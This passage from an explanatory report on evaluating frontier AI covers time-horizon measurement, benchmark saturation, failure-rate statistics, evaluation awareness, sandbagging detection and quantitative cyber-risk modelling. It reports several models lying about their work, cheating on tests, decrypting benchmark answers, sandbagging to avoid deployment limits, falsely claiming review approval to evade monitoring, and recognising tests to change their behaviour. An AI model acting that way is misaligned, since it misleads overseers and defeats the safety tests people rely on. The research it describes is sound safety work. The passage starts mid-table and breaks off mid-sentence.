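| 48 hours | 15% | 25% | 56% |

The upper end of the interval is more than 12 times the lower end. At one doubling every four months, that gap represents over a year of progress on METR's own trend. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May, METR added a notice that its task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

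The November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. However, Kinniment and colleagues end the update's title with a warning, "and are getting harder to measure".

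METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. METR's own revisions also changed the horizon estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

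Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early growth in the horizon may have looked more impressive than it was.

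A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, so someone who knew the code would often be quicker.

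### How tests run out

METR's early tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In its report for December to February, METR wrote that even the enlarged set was "nearly saturated". The set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To place a model on a scale, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the set had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 failed.

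Suppose the hardest tasks in a test take people one hour. With b at 0.8 in the formula, a model with a 40-hour horizon should pass 95% of them, and a model with a 400-hour horizon 99%. On 20 such tasks, the tenfold difference in horizon would lead to less than one extra failure on average, which chance could easily hide.

If a model gets a full score on a test by finding every flaw in a set of programs, and nobody finds signs of cheating, it can find flaws of that kind. But a model that could break into a hospital's network would be expected to get the same score as one just good enough for the test, so the test can no longer show that a model lacks the more dangerous ability. This is a serious problem for a developer whose safety argument depends on what its model cannot do.

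Scores on new tests now rise quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, agents may soon approach the maximum score on this test too.

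The UK AI Security Institute grades its cybersecurity tasks in four levels, from novice to expert. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed half. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, which normally takes a person more than ten years of experience. The length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months or faster. Models had not yet exhausted these tests, but they had gone from the bottom level to the top in about two years. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, as saying that his AI agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells AI attack tools and has a reason to promote them.

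### When a failure means little

A low score on a test might show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but only if the testers have got the model to do its best. Getting a model to do its best is called elicitation, and it includes choosing the scaffold, writing good instructions, allowing enough time and sometimes training the model further.

A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. In the two ARC-AGI-3 results, the same model scored almost 30 points lower on the standard setup. The UK AI Security Institute found something similar on SWE-bench, a public set of software problems. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. New models with a minimal scaffold did not match the best agents built on the previous generation. A tester who used only the minimal scaffold could have concluded that progress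 had stopped. The gap had narrowed by the institute's latest tests, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds matter less now or whether the best ones for new models had yet to appear.

Refusals can hide ability too. Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero points whenever it declined to answer one set of virology problems. This scoring reasonably measures what an ordinary user would get, but it understates the model's ability, and a jailbreak could elicit the answers it withheld. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, presumably to avoid this problem. A model might also perform badly on purpose, and better scaffolds would not fix that.

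People can also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The 4.16-fold uplift the study found may therefore understate how much the same models could help someone who knew how to use them. But in Active Site's trial, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so practice with chatbots may not be enough when a task depends on manual skill.

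All these errors make a model look weaker than it is, and an attacker may not make them. Attackers can also spend months on a model after its release, while testers often have only days. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release in September, and used five tasks in what it called a preliminary evaluation. Results from such short tests need a margin for what someone with more time might get the model to do, but the size of that margin is mostly guesswork.

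### Harder tests, real work and incidents

Saturated tests can be replaced, and METR has already done some of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents completed versions that would take people weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight, and used information about AI agents' work inside companies. METR's conclusion from this evidence is more useful for safety than another score near 100%: agents could complete long software projects where progress is easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

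Longer tasks take more work to test. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would require 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one full-time employee, before any model is tested. METR avoids much of this work by estimating the longest times, which makes its scale less certain in the range where the newest models fall. Judgment is even harder to test, because experts have to read and mark each answer. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were clearly below it, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

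Models look weaker on real work than on benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares time horizons that commentators had extrapolated from benchmark scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The two sets contain different kinds of tasks, so we can't use these ratios to correct benchmark results, but a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a week-long horizon can do a week of an employee's work.

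A low success rate is less reassuring when the task is an attack. An employee who gets one report in four right is no use, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 94%. The true figure would be lower because real attempts often fail for the same reason, as the GPT-5 results suggest. Still, performance on a company's ordinary work is a poor guide to performance at crime, and testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid.

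Incidents are the evidence closest to the actual harm. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, they showed that such agents could break into a real company, and nobody had to design a task or find a control group. But the evidence comes at the same time as the damage, and a year with no known incidents is hard to interpret. It could mean that nobody tried, that the safeguards worked, or that nobody noticed. For harms that must never happen, incident data can only come from near misses and less severe cases.

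These substitutes work best for software and cybersecurity, where testers can build a practice network and a computer can check who broke in. Laboratory biology has no comparable shortcut. If Active Site had begun a new trial on 1 December 2026 and kept its previous pace, it would publish the results in about August 2027.

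## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, but developers also need to know what it will do once people rely on it, such as whether it will ignore a restriction or lie about its work. They test it in a sample of situations and infer how it will behave in all others. Even under ideal conditions, showing that a serious failure is very rare takes an enormous number of tests.

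### Three million trials

Suppose a model fails with an unknown probability p each time, and testers see no failure in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Testers who want 95% confidence reject any p that would make the clean result less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they can reject every p for which pn is above 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

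3/n

After 300 clean trials, testers can rule out failure rates above 1%. They need three million clean trials to rule out a rate of one in a million. That is a reasonable standard for a popular product, because at ten million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about ten times.

Actual tests of behaviour are much smaller. Anthropic's broadest one is an automated audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model through a scenario and an AI judge scores the transcript. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions, according to *Section 4a*, a page of third-party notes on the model's system card (the report published with it). If a kind of failure never appeared in those sessions, the formula would put its rate at no more than about 1 in 770. But this holds only if the sessions were independent, the judge noticed every failure, and the scenarios were representative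 of real use.

The sessions were not fully independent, because they covered only about 1,150 scenarios. If a model nearly always behaves the same way in the same scenario, repeating the scenario adds little information, and the bound is closer to 1 in 380. Failures in use are not independent either. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

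Judges also miss some failures. If a judge catches only a fraction s of them, the bound rises to 3/(sn), so a judge that catches half doubles the bound. Human reviewers can miss failures too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks that offer a forbidden shortcut. An automated grader marked some attempts as cheating, and peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's description of its work looked honest. The code showed that the model had lied about the numbers in its solution.

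Making tests representative of real use is the hardest condition to meet. Testers choose difficult scenarios because ordinary ones would rarely provoke a failure. They therefore tend to overestimate how often the failures they thought of will occur, and learn nothing about the others. Tests that simulate people are also less representative. Anthropic classified its test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that a model, unlike most other products, may infer that it is being tested and act differently.

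### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The easiest way to measure it is to look for remarks like "this could be a test" in the model's written reasoning, though this misses anything the model doesn't write down. Researchers can also ask the model directly. Needham and colleagues tried this, and The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that most models overestimated their own accuracy. The third way is to look for patterns in the model's internal activity that differ between tests and ordinary conversations.

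In early 2025, models rarely wrote that they thought they were being tested. In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recalled first seeing spontaneous remarks of this kind in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. The forum overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in 10–15% of Anthropic's audits. Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

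The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found the same ability in Chinese models. It scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A few months earlier, Chinese models had scored near zero (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

More remarks about being tested don't always mean more awareness. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6, but according to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributes this mostly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. Anthropic has since reported a measure based on the model's internal activity. An AI investigator examines each audit transcript using interpretability tools, which read that activity, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally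 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the older percentages, which only count remarks.

Some of the increase seems to come from ordinary training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces it in the company's o3 model. The model said it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests before one stretch of training meant only to improve capabilities, and in 20.6% after it, although that training included no alignment tests. The model also reasoned more about graders and monitors, a habit related to reward-seeking. It sometimes called them "watchers" or "scoreboard",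 which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review, so a search for the word "test" would have undercounted this reasoning.

In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises the concern that models give the answers evaluators expect instead of acting as they would in daily use. OpenAI therefore supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by running auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

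### When recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Researchers can check whether it does by changing only what it believes about its situation.

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. They looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a correct purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from a wrong one. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for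 a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

So the tests made these models look less safe than they were, which is better than making them look safer. A result for Fable 5.2 suggests that tests can also err in the other direction. When peralice added a line to one task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment. It doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hints at what the test measures as well as saying that it is a test.

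Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of the tasks that peralice had built as traps, but it did cheat on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. Someone who had tested the model only on the traps would have thought it much more honest than it was.

Recognising a test can also inflate a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web, the model worked out which benchmark it was in and decrypted the answers. Like the cheating METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol, these runs are poor evidence of the skill the test is meant to measure.

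### Detecting sandbagging

If a model sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability, on a test of dangerous capabilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report a mild form of sandbagging in o3. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score will stop its developers from deploying it. The released version took the undesired action in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of capabilities training. When the researchers reversed the scenario, so that a low score would block deployment, reasoning about the evaluation no longer increased over training.

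Sandbagging is easier to suspect than to confirm. In November 2026, widely read posts on X accused Claude of sabotaging AI research. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the agent did the same programming but was told different things about how people would use the code. In one version, it was told that the code would help train a new model and that no human would review it. Quality fell by 25% in the first run, but in a larger rerun the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive. The agent's work also cost more in that version. This increase was more consistent, but it may just mean that the agent checked its work more.

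The best public test of detection methods is a game that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). The game compared ten methods. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let a referee confirm that the hidden ability was real. The other three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people, who did not know which models were which, then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, and another 80 in which they could also train the models.

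The blue team lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. With training it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts worked badly. Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better, but the harmless habits set off false alarms.

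Training was still useful for measuring what a model can do. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging, but it was the better estimate of ability in either case. Training on examples from other tests did not work, so an assessor needs a correct answer to the kind of question at issue. Such answers may be hard to get once models can do things that no expert can.

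The blue team's work may have been harder in the game than it would be in practice, because its opponents had trained the models directly to underperform, so the models had no plan to write down. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might reveal them in its reasoning, but it might also resist the training that worked here. Taylor and colleagues used one base model, questions with clear answers and a single blue team, and don't claim to have measured a detection rate.

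### Tests that are harder to recognise

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI has found that inconsistent data or implausible replies from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. The researcher Ivanov says his LURE tests, which look for scheming, are indistinguishable from production data. This is promising for the models he used, but a stronger model may notice differences that a weaker one missed. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that researchers can't check a measure of realism without deployment data, because they need to know how the model behaves outside tests.

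Developers could also make real use look more like a test, as Brazilek and Ornament (2026) suggest in *Plan B for Alignment*. They point out that a covertly misaligned model might play safe and behave well unless it was sure it was in real use. Keeping the model in doubt might restrain it, but only for as long as it couldn't tell that it was in real use.

OpenAI builds tests from real conversations in a recent deployment. It removes identifying details, keeps the earlier turns unchanged and has the new model write the next reply. The tests therefore need no invented scenarios and reflect the mix of requests that users recently sent. To find out whether outsiders could do something similar with public data, OpenAI had five of its models answer about 100,000 conversations sampled from the WildChat collection. It graded the answers for 19 kinds of bad behaviour and compared the rates with its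 best estimates from production. People use AI differently now than when those chats took place, so the public set may miss some current failures.

Replaying old conversations with a new model is a good way to estimate how often common failures will happen. It works less well for rare failures, since even 100,000 replies without a failure would only rule out rates above about 1 in 33,000. Old conversations also contain only the tasks that people gave to the previous model, so they will not show how the new one behaves if users trust it with their company's servers.

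Studying sessions from real use avoids the problem of making tests realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding-agent sessions from the research organisation Transluce and a public dataset. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in another 2% or so it evaded monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved its work. A few hundred representative trials would almost certainly reveal a failure that common. If a developer's tests had missed it, the cause would be the choice of scenarios or the judge, and running more of the same tests wouldn't help.

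Automated audits cover far more situations than people could write and read by hand, and they allow direct comparison of successive models. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, and in September it reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. Over the same summer, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems that they took for simulated ones. A better audit score doesn't measure how likely such an event is.

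The judges are another source of doubt. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as investigators and judges. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that the two gave consistent trends, with no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. This gives some reassurance about bias, but two models from the same company may still overlook the same things.

### Reading the model's internal activity

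Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from the numbers it computes internally. If a pattern in those numbers is stronger during tests than in ordinary conversation, researchers can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported experiments of this kind in 2025.

Anthropic found that suppressing one such pattern in Opus 4.6 led to fewer remarks about testing and moderately more misaligned behaviour (quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). The altered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 normally did, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other patterns, or random ones as a control, had much smaller effects. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and saw its behaviour change.

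The experiment still can't show how Opus 4.6 behaves in use. The pattern may represent more than awareness of testing, and the model may recognise tests through other patterns that nobody has found. A small effect could therefore mean either that awareness hardly matters or that the researchers suppressed the wrong pattern. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers often lack. Ivanov guesses that Apollo lacked this access when it struggled to assess Opus 4.6.

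Internal activity is nevertheless the only direct evidence that a model is aware of being tested when it doesn't say so. Anthropic looked for this awareness in Mythos Preview and, according to the forum overview, found that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning.

### Whether awareness can be corrected for

Evaluation awareness has arguably done little harm so far. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use but that this had "only modest behavioral effects". OpenAI's six models behaved better in real use than in tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about graders accompanies both good and bad behaviour. Ivanov does not much mind if models always suspect a test, provided they can't tell tests from real use. Anthropic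 asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and if Claude always did, its awareness wouldn't matter.

Testers can also correct for a known rate of test awareness. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but never suspects a test in real use. Its true failure rate is then the measured rate divided by (1 − *a*). With *a* at 43%, the figure for Mythos 5.2, the true rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one. If testers saw no failures in 2,300 sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 770 to about 1 in 440. Most of the other uncertainties would justify a larger correction than this.

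But the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every kind of test. In Mythos Preview, the clear cases of recognition came mainly from scenarios that openly suggested testing and from the most extreme scenarios, such as one that told the model a misaligned AI had stolen it. If a model recognises nearly all of the tests about catastrophic actions, those tests provide almost no information about what it would do in real use, even if its average recognition rate is low. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, readers can't tell whether a correction should raise or lower the estimated risk.

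A company could provide better evidence on common failures by publishing the rate it expects for each type before every release, and the rate in real traffic a few weeks later. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and production. If the gaps stayed small over several generations while awareness kept rising, the relaxed view would be well supported. If they grew, or changed direction from one model to the next, tests on the latest model would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

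Data from real use will not show whether tests predict rare and severe failures, because few conversations give a model the opportunity to fail in these ways. To predict such failures, researchers would need to know why a model behaves well in tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a scenario that strongly pushes o3 to falsify a log. Between the end of capabilities training and release, the rate of falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons or to stop mentioning the grader. OpenAI is still working on a way to distinguish these two explanations.

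## Estimating risk from test results

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not be enough to estimate the risk from it. The likelihood and severity of harm also depend on factors outside the model: how many people want to do the harm, how often they try, how well their targets defend themselves, and how much a successful attack harms the victims. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. The paper draws on a workshop that Jackson, Raman and colleagues held with 22 experts.

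The same test score can correspond to very different levels of risk. A model that can exploit a known flaw in a type of firewall is dangerous while thousands of companies still run the old version, and almost harmless once they have all installed the update, even though its score on a test of that flaw hasn't changed.

Some industries set limits on risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set limits on capabilities instead. Crossing such a limit shows that a harm has become possible, but not how likely or severe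 it is.

Assessors need a risk model to estimate risk from a test score. The model lists the steps that lead from a danger to a harm, with a probability for each step and an estimate of the damage.

### Fault trees and event trees

The classic methods come from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

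A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards. Analysts write "core damage" at the top and ask which combinations of failures would cause it. They connect these failures with AND and OR gates, and continue until they reach simple events whose frequency they can estimate, such as a pump breaking down. At an AND gate every event must happen, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. At an OR gate one event is enough, and for two independent events A and B

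P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

An event tree works forwards from a starting event, such as a burst pipe. It branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end.

Assuming independence can greatly affect a risk estimate. If a main pump and its backup each fail with a probability of 1 in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both makes that probability about 11 times as high. The steps of an AI-assisted attack can be linked too, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models for AI nevertheless treat their inputs as independent. Modelling the links quickly becomes laborious as inputs are added,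 since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45.

Both kinds of tree also require a list of what can go wrong. Engineers can write this list for a reactor because they know its components and how it is meant to operate. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of parts, people keep finding new uses for it, and its errors can look like correct answers. Omitting a way of failing in effect sets its probability to zero, so the workshop participants suspected that many current methods produce only a lower bound on the risk.

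To make the list more complete, assessors can use a method by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues describe. They go systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and areas of impact, and trace paths to harm in both directions. Assessors can also consult databases of past AI incidents. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attracted attention, and that they can't include events that have never happened.

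### A worked example

Imagine ten criminal groups that might attack a power company. Each has a 5% chance of making an attempt in a given year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01

or about one per century if nothing changed. Now a new AI model triples the chance of success to 6%, which raises the expected number to 0.03. AI could have this effect without a dramatic improvement at any one step. An attack with six steps, each of which works 52% of the time, succeeds about 2% of the time. If AI makes each step a fifth more likely to work, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time.

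The model has added 0.02 successful attacks per year. A safeguard that removes 90% of this addition leaves 0.002, for a total of 0.012.

The multiplier is the most uncertain input. If assessors know only that it lies between 1.2 and 10, the risk before safeguards lies between 0.012 and 0.1. The table also includes a weaker safeguard, which removes half of the added risk.

| Multiplier | No safeguard | Safeguard removes 50% | Safeguard removes 90% |
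|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.0102 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.019 |

The safeguard's effectiveness also needs evidence, which Ziosi and colleagues find is severely limited because many safeguards are new and some have no sustained record in real use. Suppose AI multiplies a risk of 0.01 by 10. A company that expects its safeguard to remove 90% of the added risk, when it removes only 50%, would underestimate the risk by 0.036, more than three times the risk before AI.

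AI may also change the inputs that the example holds fixed. If attacks became easier and ten more groups attempted them as a result, every figure in the table would double. The expected loss also depends on severity. If each successful attack caused $1 billion in damage, 0.03 successful attacks per year would mean an expected loss of $30 million per year. This is an average over many years, most of which would have no losses, with a $1 billion loss in a rare year.

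The choice of baseline can hide a growing risk. The example compares the new model with a world without AI, but Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers use their own previous model or a competitor's as the baseline. If a company released five models in a year and each raised the chance of success by 20% over the one before, every release would look as mild as the first row of the table, but together they would multiply the chance of success by about 2.5. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could match what the Fable 5 bypass offered was good evidence that the bypass added little, but not evidence about how much all the available models add together.

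### SaferAI's ransomware estimate

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, applies the same kind of calculation to real crimes. It presents nine risk models, for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

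One of the nine covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, stealing a company's data and also encrypting it. For a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues estimated these inputs from police, industry and press sources:

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
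| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

The average ransom is low because it includes the 70% of victims who are assumed to pay nothing. The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the probabilities assigned to steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. These include a 65% chance of moving from one machine to others and an 80% chance of encrypting the data and preventing its recovery. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed 128 times. At about $0.8 million per success, the annual damage would be $102 million.

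The next step was to estimate how AI changes each input. No dataset links benchmark scores to crime, so Murray and colleagues asked experts for estimates (expert elicitation). *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on this method because there are few precedents, and cites its successful use by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

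SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached agreed to take part. They considered tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). For each task, they estimated what an input to the risk model would become if AI could solve that task and all easier ones. They gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. After an online discussion led by experienced forecasters, they answered again. With ten inputs and five tasks per benchmark, each expert faced about 50 judgments. The process takes weeks or months.

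A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the answers. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

Nine experts could not do this for all nine scenarios, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for eight of them. These were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different professional personas. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk can be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

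AI at its October 2025 level increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts raised their estimate of the most likely number of groups from 10 to 12, and to about 18 for AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The estimated risk fell for espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. One campaign doesn't establish a yearly loss, but it makes a reduction in risk hard to believe.

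Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can use an AI model without any safeguards, which would overstate the risk from a well-protected model. The risk models also leave out new kinds of attack, which would understate it. The human experts also made some odd judgments. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

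SaferAI's method has an advantage when models change quickly because it ties experts' estimates to benchmark results. Assessors can estimate a new model's risk by entering its scores, without convening a new panel. But once models saturate the benchmarks, the method produces the same risk estimate for all of them.

### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

SaferAI runs its calculations through a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The variables in SaferAI's networks follow the steps of a single type of attack. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed a broader network that also includes defences and attackers' habits, to estimate whether AI-enabled cyber threats have crossed a threshold into intolerable risk.

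New evidence changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Say that assessors see a 30% chance that a model could run a whole phishing campaign by itself. They have a test that an able model passes 90% of the time and a less able one passes 40% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is able rises to

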